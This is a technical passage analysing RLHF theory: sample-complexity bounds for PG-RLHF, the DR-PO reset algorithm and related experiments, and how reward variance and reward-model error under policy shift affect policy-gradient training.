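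| Comparisons per phase, M_HF | 1/ε⁶ |
| Samples per phase to measure coverage, K | 1/ε¹² |
| All comparisons, N·M_HF | 1/ε¹² |
| All samples | 1/ε¹⁸ |

Halving the permitted error ε multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 4,096 and the number of samples by 262,144. Most of the samples are used to measure coverage, and policy optimisation uses only about 1/ε¹⁴ samples.

PC-PG needed about 1/ε¹¹ samples, so learning the reward makes the bound considerably worse. This is mainly because the number of phases rises from about 1/ε³ to 1/ε⁶. The fitted weights can be wrong in directions that no policy has explored yet, and extra comparisons within the same phase don't correct these errors. The full bound has a separate term for this error, which the short version omits. To make that term small, Du and colleagues set the threshold κ to about ε⁵, so pairs take far longer to become familiar.

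The projection argument would also help here if we carried it through the rest of the proof, because κ would then only have to be about ε² and N about 1/ε³. The totals would fall to about 1/ε⁶ comparisons and 1/ε¹¹ samples, which matches PC-PG's sample rate. The proof technique therefore seems to account for much of the extra data that the earlier bounds require for learning the reward.

Even the published bound for PG-RLHF requires fewer comparisons than a generic conversion would. Combining PC-PG with the interface of Wang and colleagues, using their general method for making an algorithm tolerate small reward errors, would need about 1/ε²² comparisons, though only about 1/ε¹¹ samples. PG-RLHF's comparison bound is lower because the proof is based on how reward errors affect this particular algorithm.

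### Why the questions are a small share of the data

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues reported in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* that an agent could learn complex tasks with human feedback on fewer than 1 per cent of its interactions. Du and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation for this result.

Du and colleagues explain that PG-RLHF needs only about 1/T as many comparisons as policy-optimisation samples because it fits the reward once per phase and then uses it for T rounds of policy evaluation. Each phase requires M_HF comparisons and about T·M_SGD samples. They treat M_HF and M_SGD as roughly equal because the reward error and the Q-value error both shrink with the fourth root of the data.

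The ratio reflects a real property of reward models, which can score any number of trajectories after people have stopped answering, but it is weak evidence of how many questions are necessary. The denominator counts T batches of samples because PG-RLHF draws a fresh batch for each update and then discards it. With T = 200 and equal batch sizes, an algorithm that reused one batch for all its updates would raise the share from about 0.25 per cent to nearly 20 per cent without asking any more questions.

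M_HF and M_SGD also have the same exponent but different constants. Under the appendix's settings, their ratio is about

2²⁵ · log(5N) · d² (1 − γ)⁴ / (4 · c_MLE² · c_base).

The factor 2²⁵ is about 34 million, so for 110 features and a discount of 0.9, the ratio is more than 10 million before dividing by c_MLE² and c_base. Both are below 1, so dividing by them raises the ratio further. As ε shrinks, the two numbers grow at the same rate up to logarithms, but they are far from equal under these settings. If c_MLE is very small, the comparisons can outnumber everything else. The share then approaches one half, because each comparison uses two trajectories.

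OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT don't fit the pattern well either. It used rankings on 33,000 prompts, each giving at least six comparisons, for a total of at least 198,000. The PPO stage used 31,000 prompts, so it would have needed more than 600 responses per prompt to bring the share below 1 per cent. Even if each ranking counts as one question, it would have needed more than 100. The share is much smaller if every token counts as a sample, so any such percentage depends heavily on the unit.

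### The Bidirectional Lock experiment

Du and colleagues tested PG-RLHF in a small environment with 22 states and two locks, each five positions long. The agent has five actions, one of which is always the good one. In the start state, the good action leads into the better lock. The other four lead, with equal probability, to the good side of the worse lock or the bad side of either. From then on, the good action advances with probability 0.95, and any mistake moves the agent permanently to the bad side.

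Completing the better lock gives a reward of 1 and completing the other gives 0.3. Each state on the bad side gives 0.02, so an agent that maximizes only immediate reward has an incentive to stay there.

The discount factor was 0.9, and K, M_SGD and M_HF were all 2,500. Each algorithm had 50 independent runs. PG-RLHF got about as close to the best policy as PC-PG did when given the true reward.

The number of phases, N, is 30 in the paper but 50 in Du and colleagues' conference slides. The difference affects the totals in the table, which are calculated from the shares in the slides, but not the share of questions, because N multiplies both the comparisons and the samples.

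| NPG updates per phase, T | Comparisons as a share of samples | Samples if N = 30 | Samples if N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.962% | 7.8 million | 13.0 million |
| 100 | 0.490% | 15.3 million | 25.5 million |
| 200 | 0.248% | 30.3 million | 50.5 million |

The number of comparisons is the same in every row, at 75,000 with 30 phases or 125,000 with 50. The share falls only because the algorithm collects more samples. The percentages equal 1/(2T + 4), which follows from the chosen settings, and Du and colleagues computed the counts before any run began. The percentages therefore don't show that few comparisons are enough, which has to be judged by the quality of the final policies.

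Those policies show that the fitted rewards were good enough for this task. But the task is tiny, and its reward depends only on the state. With 110 state–action pairs, 75,000 comparisons are about 680 per pair, and 125,000 are about 1,140. A practical system couldn't collect comparisons at that rate.

The experiment is also a weak test of exploration. A uniform policy completes the better lock about once in 3,800 episodes, if no episode stops early, and each phase includes at least 125,000 samples for policy evaluation. The locks in the PC-PG experiments had ten actions and up to 15 positions, which makes random success far less likely. Since PC-PG was the only other algorithm tested, the results don't show whether collecting new comparisons in each phase worked better than collecting them all at the start.

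The experiment's settings were also far from the theorem's. For ε = 0.1, the formula in the appendix gives about 90 billion NPG updates per phase, but the experiment used at most 200.

### The constant from the logistic model

The weakest part of the guarantee is the constant c_MLE. It is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward gap g that the analysis allows:

c_MLE = 1 / (2 + exp(g) + exp(−g)).

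At a gap of 10, the slope is about 4.5 in 100,000. The required number of comparisons grows as 1/c_MLE², a factor of nearly 500 million at this gap. In the bound of Wang and colleagues, it similarly grows as 1/α².

For PG-RLHF, the largest gap depends on the length of the trajectories. Each step can add up to 1 to the reward, and the analysis allows the gap g to be as large as twice the maximum length. A trajectory that stops with probability 0.1 at each step has an average length of 10, but the proof requires a length that none of the sampled trajectories exceeds. Even a limit that a single trajectory has a 1 in 200 chance of exceeding is about 53 steps, which makes the gap 106 and 1/c_MLE² about 10⁹².

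The dependence on the longest trajectory also makes the parameter choices circular. Sampling more trajectories makes the longest one longer, so the proof's length limit grows with the logarithm of M_HF. The theorem's statement omits this logarithm, which is usually harmless, but here it is inside an exponential, so 1/c_MLE grows at least as fast as M_HF to the power 2/(1 − γ). Since M_HF must itself be at least proportional to 1/c_MLE², it would have to exceed its own value raised to the power 4/(1 − γ). For a discount of 0.9, that means M_HF > M_HF⁴⁰, which is impossible for any number above 1.

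The appendix's formulas therefore have no solution as written, and the polynomial rates in the table hold only if something else keeps c_MLE fixed. Stopping every trajectory at a set length would repair the proof. With a discount of 0.9, stopping after 44 steps changes any policy's value by less than 0.1. The gap is then at most 88, but 1/c_MLE² is still about 10⁷⁶.

Bounding a trajectory's total reward would help much more. In the Bidirectional Lock, the total reward is never more than 1, so the true gaps never exceed 1 and the slope never falls below 0.197. The corresponding factor is 26, which helps explain why 2,500 comparisons per phase could work when the theorem requires vastly more.

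In the one-step form for language models, every trajectory has length one, so g is at most 2. But this bound assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which means people prefer the best possible response to the worst only 73 per cent of the time. Stronger preferences require a wider range of rewards, and c_MLE shrinks exponentially as the range widens. Some later algorithms for language models remove this exponential dependence.

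### The baseline policy and the linear reward

PG-RLHF compares every trajectory with one from the same baseline policy. Du and colleagues explain that this makes it easier to control which directions the comparisons cover. The drawback, as with the fixed trajectory in Wang and colleagues' interface, is that policies much better than the baseline win nearly every comparison.

The theorem also assumes that the feature difference from the baseline, φ(τ) − φ(τ_base), varies enough in every direction. For any starting pair and any policy, its average square in each direction must be at least c_base times that of φ(τ_base), for some c_base above zero.

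No positive c_base satisfies this condition if the features are one-hot and the start state never recurs. Every trajectory that begins there, including every baseline trajectory, contains exactly one action from the start state. The difference between a trajectory's number of visits to the start state and the baseline's is therefore always zero, while the baseline's own count is always one. The Bidirectional Lock has this structure, so it violates the condition as written.

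The proof still works in that case, because it uses the condition only on average over the cover, and most trajectories from the cover begin in other states. Averaging doesn't help in the one-step form, because every trajectory contains exactly one action, so with one-hot features the total number of actions is always the same on both sides of a comparison. The problem comes from a harmless constant that comparisons always leave undetermined. A modified proof could probably ignore this constant, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover this case.

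The assumption of a linear reward is more restrictive in practice. The bound accounts for nonlinear Q-values through the transfer error, but has no similar term for a nonlinear reward. If no weight vector reproduces the true reward exactly, the maximum-likelihood fit can settle on the wrong weights however many answers people give, and the theorem doesn't bound the resulting error.

### The neural version

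Du and colleagues address this limitation with a second algorithm, NN-PG-RLHF, which uses neural networks for the policy, the Q-function and the reward. Each network has two layers and m hidden units. The algorithm trains only the first layer and keeps its weights within a fixed distance of their random initial values.

Under this restriction, a wide network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, with features that depend on the initial weights. The proof can then follow the proof for the linear case, with md features instead of d. This analysis doesn't capture practical networks' ability to learn new features during training, which is one of their main strengths.

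The new difficulty is that the true reward may not match any network of finite width. Du and colleagues assume the true reward belongs to a class of infinitely wide networks, and take the closest network of width m as a substitute. People's answers follow the true reward, so they are slightly biased as evidence about the substitute. They prove the fitted network still comes close to the substitute, up to errors from the limited number of answers, training and this bias.

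The bound has the same terms as before, plus an error for training the reward network and an approximation error that Du and colleagues describe as scaling as m^(−1/16), where m is the network's width. Halving that last term requires a network 65,536 times as wide. If the constant factor were 1, reducing the term to 0.1 would require 10¹⁶ hidden units.

Widening the network also makes other parts of the bound worse. The bonus term grows in proportion to m, and the counterpart of c_MLE shrinks exponentially in √m, because the proof allows the network's output to be as large as about √m. The approximation error in the reward-learning lemma is inversely proportional to this constant, so if we take the constants literally, the error grows as the network gets wider, and the theorem doesn't show that a wide enough network will succeed.

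This is probably a flaw in the bound rather than the algorithm. In a network with random signs in its second layer, the contributions of the hidden units mostly cancel, so the initial output is typically of constant size even when m is large. A proof that used this fact might avoid the exponential factor. The experiment tested the linear algorithm with one-hot features, so it provides no evidence about the neural version.

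### No reference policy and no base model

PG-RLHF corrects errors in the learned reward by collecting new comparisons, whereas the usual training of language models uses a KL penalty to try to keep the policy away from responses on which the reward model may be wrong. In the three-response example from the first section, a weak KL penalty let the policy move almost entirely to response C, which the reward model overrated. PG-RLHF, which has no KL penalty, would try C, and in the next phase people would compare C with the baseline and find that it was bad.

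PG-RLHF can guarantee a result close to the best policy, even if the best policy is very different from the initial one. But it has to deliberately produce unfamiliar behaviour, including behaviour that turns out to be bad, and people have to be available to judge it in every phase.

The guarantee also doesn't depend on the quality of the initial policy given to the algorithm, and in familiar states NPG begins each phase from a uniform policy. The bound and the number of phases would be the same for a pretrained model that already answers most prompts well as for one that chooses tokens at random. For ε = 0.1, the factor 1/ε⁶ alone comes to a million phases, each of which has to wait for a new set of human answers.

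## DR-PO: starting from labelled responses instead of exploring

PC-PG explores to find useful starting points for training, such as positions partway along the chain of 20 choices. DR-PO, the algorithm in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), takes its starting points from existing responses instead. It has no exploration bonus and collects no new human feedback during training.

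### Why a language model can restart anywhere

A language model's state is only the prompt and the text written so far, so a developer can feed in half of an old response and let the model continue it. This takes no more computation than generating from the bare prompt. Restarting a robot halfway through a task, by contrast, means physically putting everything back in place.

Where restarting is impossible, an algorithm can run an older policy for a while and then switch to the one in training. PPO++, from *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023), works this way. (The "reference resets" that Huang and colleagues study are a different operation, which replaces the reference policy with the newly trained one.)

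### The algorithm

DR-PO starts from a supervised fine-tuned model, which also serves as the reference policy π_ref. The theory assumes two datasets, both sampled from π_ref: M pairs of responses that people have compared, and a possibly much larger set of responses without labels. Training then goes as follows:

1. Fit a reward model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. It stays fixed from here on.
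2. Pick an unlabelled response at random and cut it off at a random position.
3. Choose the next action from π_ref or from the current policy, with equal probability, and let the current policy write the rest. Record the learned reward of everything after the cut.
4. After N such rollouts, fit a Q-function to the recorded rewards by least squares.
5. Make an NPG update that also pulls the policy back towards π_ref.

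Steps 2 to 5 repeat T times, and the algorithm outputs one of the T policies at random. With step size η and KL coefficient β, the update in step 5 is

new π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s)^(ηβ/(1+ηβ)) · π(a|s)^(1/(1+ηβ)) · exp(ηQ(s, a)/(1+ηβ)).

If β is zero, this is the ordinary NPG update.

### Where the resets enter the proof

The performance difference lemma implies that the fitted Q-function has to be accurate in the states that the target policy π* visits, but least squares guarantees accuracy only on the distribution the data came from.

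An ordinary policy gradient collects its data with the current policy, which may stop visiting those states. In DR-PO, the states come from π_ref in every round, so a single ratio, fixed before training starts, converts the average error on the data into an error on the states of π*:

C_ST = the largest value of d^π*(s, a) / d^π_ref(s, a) over all steps, states and actions,

where d is the probability of visiting a state and taking an action at a given step. Mixing the two policies in step 3 makes the fit accurate for the actions of both π* and the current policy. It also removes the explicit factor A, the number of actions, that appeared in the earlier bound for sampled NPG. The rest of the proof is the usual NPG argument.

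On the chain, C_ST is about 8 if π_ref makes each choice correctly 90 per cent of the time. If π_ref chooses uniformly, C_ST is about a trillion, because almost no stored run gets near the end. Resets prevent training from losing π_ref's coverage, but they can't add to it.

### The guarantee

With high probability, DR-PO's true value falls short of that of π* by at most the following sum, up to constants inside the two ε terms:

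(√C_TR + √C_near) · ε_reward + 2H√C_ST · ε_Q + 2H^(3/2) · r_max · log C_ST / √T + βH log C_ST.

Here r_max is the largest possible total reward of a trajectory. The reward error ε_reward is about κ√(log|R|/M), where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and κ is one divided by the smallest slope of the preference curve. The critic's error ε_Q is about r_max·√(log|F|/N), where |F| is the number of candidate Q-functions. C_TR is the same kind of ratio as C_ST, but for whole trajectories, and C_near is a third ratio, which concerns the reward.

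The last term comes from the KL penalty, so β has to be small for the policy to come close to π*.

"General function approximation" here means that neither the rewards nor the Q-functions have to be linear, and that the bound contains no eluder dimension. However, the candidate functions must include the true reward function and the Q-function of every policy that appears during training. The theorem also assumes that the maximum-likelihood and least-squares problems are solved exactly. These are ordinary supervised-learning problems, which is a big improvement on searching a confidence set, but nobody can guarantee finding the global minimum of either for a neural network.

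For an error of ε, the number of updates, T, and the number of rollouts per round, N, both grow as 1/ε². The total number of rollouts therefore grows as 1/ε⁴, compared with about 1/ε¹¹ samples for PC-PG and 1/ε¹⁸ for PG-RLHF. The constants are still large, so the formula gives about 130 million updates for the chain with a 90 per cent policy and ε = 0.1.

### Which policies the data cover

For a language model, C_ST and C_TR are equal, because the final state contains the whole response. Both are the largest value of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

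This makes a single ideal response a poor target. If π_ref gives each of the response's 53 tokens a probability of one half, the ratio is about 9 × 10¹⁵. A better target is π_ref restricted to the best 1 per cent of its own responses to each prompt, for which the ratio is 100. This target is modest, because about 300 draws from π_ref have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such response, and a good enough reward model could pick it out. For targets like this, DR-PO's advantage is that the trained model needs only one draw.

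Chang and colleagues cite lower bounds from *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* to show that some condition on whole trajectories is unavoidable when people judge whole trajectories.

### The reward also has to hold up on the trained policy

C_near is the weakest part of the theorem. The reward model must be accurate on responses from both π* and the policy that DR-PO produces. Otherwise, the latter might score well only because its estimated reward is too high. Chang and colleagues show that the trained policy's KL divergence from π_ref is at most T·r_max/β in every state. They define C_near as the largest trajectory ratio for any policy within that bound.

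A limit on the KL divergence barely constrains this ratio. If a policy moves 1 per cent of its probability to a response with probability 10⁻³⁰ under π_ref, the divergence is only about 0.63, but the ratio is 10²⁸. The limit also grows as 1/ε³ under the recommended settings. Chang and colleagues say the number of comparisons grows as 1/ε², but that holds only if C_near stays bounded as ε shrinks.

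Unrolling the update rule gives a tighter limit. However many updates there are, no action's probability exceeds exp(r_max/β) times its probability under π_ref. This removes the factor T, but the limit is still exponential in r_max/β. In the one-step form, with rewards between 0 and 1, C_ST = 100 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 10⁶⁰.

The appendix gives a weaker condition, which compares the reward model's errors on the two policies instead of using the probability ratio. If the reward depends on a few features that the comparisons cover well, the resulting measure can be far smaller than the ratio. For a neural reward model, nobody knows how large it is.

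DR-PO handles the logistic curve better than PG-RLHF because it assumes a limit on a trajectory's total reward rather than on each step's reward. With that limit fixed, the factor κ² doesn't grow with the horizon.

### What DR-PO gives up

A developer can run DR-PO on an existing dataset, but its guarantee, unlike PG-RLHF's, doesn't cover the best possible policy. If π_ref never produces some excellent response, DR-PO won't either, because every update multiplies by a power of the probability π_ref gives that response. If π_ref produces it once in a billion attempts, the bound requires on the order of a billion rollouts per round.

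In the three-response example from the first section, no labeller had seen the overrated response C, although π_ref gave it a probability of 0.01. If both responses in each pair are sampled from π_ref, about 2 per cent of pairs include C. With 100 pairs, there is a 13 per cent chance that none includes C, but with 10,000 pairs, about 200 would.

### The 2024 experiments

Chang and colleagues tested DR-PO with PPO's update in place of NPG. The main task was TL;DR, in which a model summarises Reddit posts. The policies and the reward model were based on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. For 600 test posts, GPT-4 compared each model's summary with one written by a person. They also tested DPO, which trains directly on the preference comparisons without a separate reward model.

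| Method | Win rate against human summaries | Reward-model score | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.6% | −0.51 | – |
| DPO | 52.6% | – | 37.3 |
| PPO | 62.3% | 1.17 | 16.3 |
| DR-PO | 70.2% | 1.52 | 16.8 |

These are averages over three training runs. DR-PO beat PPO by eight points at nearly the same KL divergence, so it didn't win simply by moving further from the reference policy. In a separate test with one run per setting, the win rate rose unevenly with the share of rollouts that began from a reset: 60.7 per cent with none, 61.7 with a quarter, 66.5 with half, 64.3 with three quarters and 68.5 with all.

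The same models also summarised news articles from CNN/DailyMail without further training. DR-PO won 12.0 per cent of comparisons with human summaries, while PPO won 8.5 per cent and DPO won 6.0 per cent. A model fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail won 10.5 per cent. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, DR-PO had the highest win rate at all three model sizes tested, from 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

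The results support resets in practice, but they don't test the theorem closely. In the summarisation runs, the starting points came from human-written summaries, whereas the theorem uses samples from π_ref. PPO trained on the same posts and started from a model fine-tuned on the same summaries, but it did not use the summaries again during reinforcement learning. Part of DR-PO's lead could therefore come from reusing good human text. GPT-4 is also an imperfect judge, and the two DR-PO summaries in the appendix's test examples nearly copy the posts' titles.

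Human text is a limited source of starting points because it covers only the path that a good writer takes. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) proposes mixing expert states with states from other offline data, so that the learner also practises from situations it is likely to reach on its own.

### Later tests of resets

The main later tests use reasoning problems whose answers a program can check, so they don't involve reward-model error. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 1,000 mathematics problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed in all 512 attempts. They kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each, then cut each solution at three random points between 40 and 80 per cent of its length. They trained on these prefixes along with the original problems.

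This method, PrefixRL, reached a final training accuracy on the original problems 45 percentage points above the strongest baseline with equal compute, including the compute used to find the solutions. With Qwen3-4B the lead was 30 points. The baseline model was fine-tuned on the same correct solutions before reinforcement learning, so access to the solutions alone doesn't explain the gain. *POPE* (2026) similarly found that prefixes of known solutions helped more on hard problems than a supervised warm start did. Fine-tuning made the model's output less varied, and the model then rarely tried other approaches.

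Setlur and colleagues adapt DR-PO's proof to this setting. Their starting points come from correct solutions, so they match the states of an optimal policy exactly and the ratio C_ST disappears. The bound instead depends, only logarithmically, on how unlikely the solutions were under the base model. If each solution took at most R attempts to find, the divergence is about log R. Finding each solution still takes up to R attempts, but the developer does this search only once, before training.

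Resets can provably beat standard reinforcement learning by an exponential factor. In the example used to prove this, only one string of H binary choices earns a reward. Without data, any algorithm needs about 2^H attempts, while PrefixRL needs a polynomial number. However, the dataset contains the winning string, so an algorithm could copy it. The example is therefore better evidence for the value of the data than for the advantage of resets over other ways of using it.

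Training only on prefixed problems also improved performance on the original ones, which neither theory explains. If the model had a separate parameter for every state, practising from the middle of a response could not change how it begins one. DR-PO's experiments probably relied on the same effect, because a reset in the published code supplies at least the first token of the human summary. In the main runs, the policy therefore almost never practised choosing its own first token.

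DR-PO picks the cut-off point at random, which may waste most of the rollouts. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) studies restarts from the model's own failed attempts. A state counts as improvable if some action there has an advantage above a set threshold. If a share p of the visited states is improvable and an oracle can identify them, restarting only from those states reduces the samples needed for an update by a factor of 1/p² and multiplies the guaranteed improvement by 1/p. With p = 0.1, an update needs 100 times fewer samples and the guaranteed improvement is 10 times as large.

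In practice, they replaced the oracle with the model's prediction of where its reasoning first went wrong. This method outperformed random resets and GRPO on a suite of ten reasoning benchmarks, and it learned two to three times as fast as either on a coding benchmark.

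## What a learned reward does to the policy gradient

The theorems for PG-RLHF and DR-PO both include a term for the reward model's error. But even a reward model that ranks every response correctly can slow training, because a policy gradient depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

### Why close scores give a small gradient

In the one-step setting, with a separate parameter for every response, the softmax gradient given earlier reduces to

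∂J/∂θ(y) = π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − r̄),

where r̄ is the policy's average reward on the prompt. A response therefore matters only if the policy gives it a noticeable probability and its score differs from the average. The absolute values of these components add up to the average distance between a score and r̄, which is at most the standard deviation of the scores. The reward variance, the square of that standard deviation, therefore limits the gradient. If a policy writes only responses that score between 0.70 and 0.71, the components add up to at most 0.005, however bad the responses are.

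The natural policy gradient removes only the factor π(y|x), so with a fixed step size it does little when the scores are close.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, first proved a bound of this kind for language models, whose responses share parameters. For rewards between −1 and 1, the gradient on a prompt has length at most

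6 · L · J · (reward variance)^(1/3),

where L is the number of tokens in a response and J measures how strongly the parameters can move the scores of individual tokens. The proof separates responses whose reward is within c of the average from the rest. The first group contributes at most 2LJc. By Chebyshev's inequality, the rest have total probability at most the variance divided by c², so they contribute at most 4LJ times that. Setting c to the cube root of the variance gives the bound. It also applies to PPO at the start of each batch.

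The same paper found many such prompts in three of the seven datasets of GRUE, a text-generation benchmark, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Higher learning rates, a different sampling temperature and an entropy bonus did not solve the problem. A short round of supervised fine-tuning helped, and on some datasets fine-tuning on 1 per cent of the prompts was enough to reach 96 per cent of the reward obtained by fine-tuning on all of them.

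### A lower bound on training time

A small initial gradient implies slow training only if the gradient can't grow quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that it can't in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Let v be the reward variance averaged over the training prompts, with the KL penalty counted as part of the reward. Then v grows at a rate of at most 24L²J²v^(4/3), so v^(−1/3) falls by at most 8L²J² per unit of time. If v starts out tiny, it stays tiny for a long time, during which the parameters barely move.

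Their theorem says that raising the expected reward on any prompt by g takes at least

(1 − exp(−g/9)) / (8L²J²) · v₀^(−1/3)

units of time, where v₀ is the initial variance and J is now the largest value reached during training. (The constant changes only if the KL coefficient β exceeds 10.) The bound holds for the true reward as well as the learned one. Time here means the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, in the limit of very small steps with exact gradients.

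Dividing the initial variance by a million multiplies this minimum time by 100. When every response has its own parameter, the exponent is −1/2 instead of −1/3, so the same change multiplies the minimum time by 1,000.

The language-model version of the theorem is very weak because its constant is tiny, about 5 × 10⁻⁹ for responses of 512 tokens, g = 0.1 and J = 1. Even with a variance of 10⁻⁶, the theorem implies only that training needs at least about five plain gradient steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. The theorem identifies a mechanism, but experiments are needed to measure how much it matters at realistic variances.

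High reward variance doesn't guarantee fast training either. If a policy has a separate parameter for each of N equally likely responses, the squared length of the gradient is the reward variance divided by N. *MMR1* (2025) proves a partial converse, that the expected improvement under REINFORCE is at least a constant times the reward variance, but the constant depends on the model.

### An accurate ranking that trains slowly

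Suppose a policy chooses among three responses, and developers can train it with either of two reward models.

| Response | Initial probability | True reward | Flat model | Misordered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The flat model ranks all three pairs correctly. The misordered model ranks B and C in the wrong order, so its accuracy is two thirds. With exact gradients, steps of size 1 and no KL penalty, training on the misordered model raises the probability of A above one half on the fifth step. Training on the flat model takes about 460 steps. The theorem for separate parameters gives a minimum of about 70 steps for the same gain in true reward.

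Razin and colleagues prove a general version for policies with a separate parameter per response. For any initial policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while another trains the policy much faster with an accuracy of at most 2 divided by the number of responses, or 0.2 per cent for 1,000 responses. The second model works because the few pairs it ranks correctly put one good response clearly above all the others. The guaranteed training time still grows in inverse proportion to that response's initial probability, so the result doesn't help with responses the policy almost never writes.

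Multiplying the flat model's scores by 100 would fix the problem in this example, because the scores would then equal the true rewards. With sampled gradients, rescaling also amplifies the noise, and Razin and colleagues report that rescaling did not change the pattern in preliminary experiments. The original GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores within each group of responses, which removes the effect of scale but can turn meaningless differences in score into large updates.

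Small reward gaps do more harm under a KL penalty, because they then affect the best policy as well as the speed of training. At β = 0.05, the exact solution of the penalised problem gives A a probability of only 0.23 under the flat model, so even unlimited training would barely improve the policy. Under the misordered model, A's probability is almost 1.

Accuracy matters more for best-of-N sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. This method uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

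### Why a reward model can suit one policy and not another

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose a prompt has two good responses, G and H, and a reward model scores G at 1 and everything else at −1. The reward variance is 0.64 for a policy that writes G a fifth of the time, but 0.000004 for one that writes H a fifth of the time and G once in a million attempts. If the first policy writes H just as rarely, a second reward model that scores H at 1 and everything else at −1 swaps the two variances.

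Razin and colleagues use this construction to prove that neither reward model is better for all policies, even among policies that start with the same true reward. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to a policy can't reflect this dependence on the policy. Earlier sections showed that rare good behaviour makes the gradient small, and the construction shows that it is also one cause of low reward variance.

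### The experiments on reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B and then trained it with RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE that computes its baseline from the other responses to the same prompt. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward and labelled the comparisons. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by dividing the true reward's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which preserved the ranking of responses to each prompt.

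The table shows three of the five trained models, the flattened one and the true reward, after normalisation to a common scale.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
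| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the flattened reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned rewards even worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate models also reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the initial policy.

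Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with the average of variance and overall accuracy. These correlations come from only six models, one of which was deliberately flat. When the experiment was repeated with Pythia-1B, the correlation for variance alone fell to 0.41. Also fine-tuning Pythia-1B on the reward-model training data made the reward models' variances more alike, and the correlation fell to 0.26.

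The five trained models don't cleanly separate variance from accuracy, because training on more of the policy's own responses raised both measures on those responses. The flattened reward does separate them, but it's an artificial case in which half the prompts contributed almost nothing to the gradient.

A second experiment used four public reward models with several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and those gains didn't carry over to the true reward.

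### Old comparisons, new responses

RM-Gemma-2B fails because it is inaccurate. This problem can get worse as training moves the policy away from the older responses used to fit the reward model.

Let e(x, y) be the learned reward minus the true reward, and let w(x, y) be the probability of a prompt and response under the current policy divided by their probability in the old data. The policy's learned reward overstates or understates its true reward by the average of e over its own responses. Rewriting this as an average over the old data and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

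|E_new[e]| = |E_old[w · e]| ≤ √(E_old[w²] · E_old[e²]).

The first factor under the root, E_old[w²], is a coverage factor that equals 1 if the new policy matches the old data and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that were rare in that data. The second factor is the reward model's mean squared error on the old data.

If the policy narrows to 1 per cent of the old responses, keeping their relative frequencies, the coverage factor is 100. With a mean squared error of 0.01, the bound is √(100 × 0.01) = 1, which is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

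The error in a policy's estimated reward can still equal the bound. A reward model that is right on 99 per cent of old responses and wrong by 1 on the rest has a mean squared error of 0.01, but if a policy moves entirely to that 1 per cent, the model's estimate of its reward is off by 1. In the three-response example from the first section, the learned reward of the policy trained at β = 0.2 is too high by 1.757, just under the bound of 1.758.

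### What the 2026 bounds add

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, build this inequality into a bound on the gap between a policy's measured objective and its true one. They include a practical detail that most theory leaves out, which is that developers estimate the KL penalty from sampled log-ratios, log(π/π_ref), and often clip extreme values to a range from −τ to τ. With n fresh prompts and m responses to each, the gap is, with probability 1 − δ, at most the sum of three terms:

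- **sampling error:** (1 + 2βτ) · (√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nm)));
- **reward shift:** the square root of the coverage factor times the mean squared error;
- **clipping error:** β times the average amount by which clipping shortens the log-ratios.

The theorem assumes that the coverage factor and the mean squared error are finite, and that the log-ratio has a finite average size. It doesn't require the reward to be linear. With 10,000 prompts, four responses each, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the sampling error is about 0.04. If the reward-shift term is 1, collecting more prompts would make little difference.

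A smaller τ reduces the sampling error but increases the clipping error. In the same example, the bound is smallest when clipping affects about 4 per cent of responses, and this share falls as the number of prompts grows.

The first theorem covers a policy fixed before the evaluation. A second version lets developers pick the policy using the evaluation data, and choosing among M saved checkpoints adds only log M inside the square roots of the sampling error. Neither version establishes whether gradient steps will find a good policy. The mean squared error is also hard to measure, because nobody observes the true reward.

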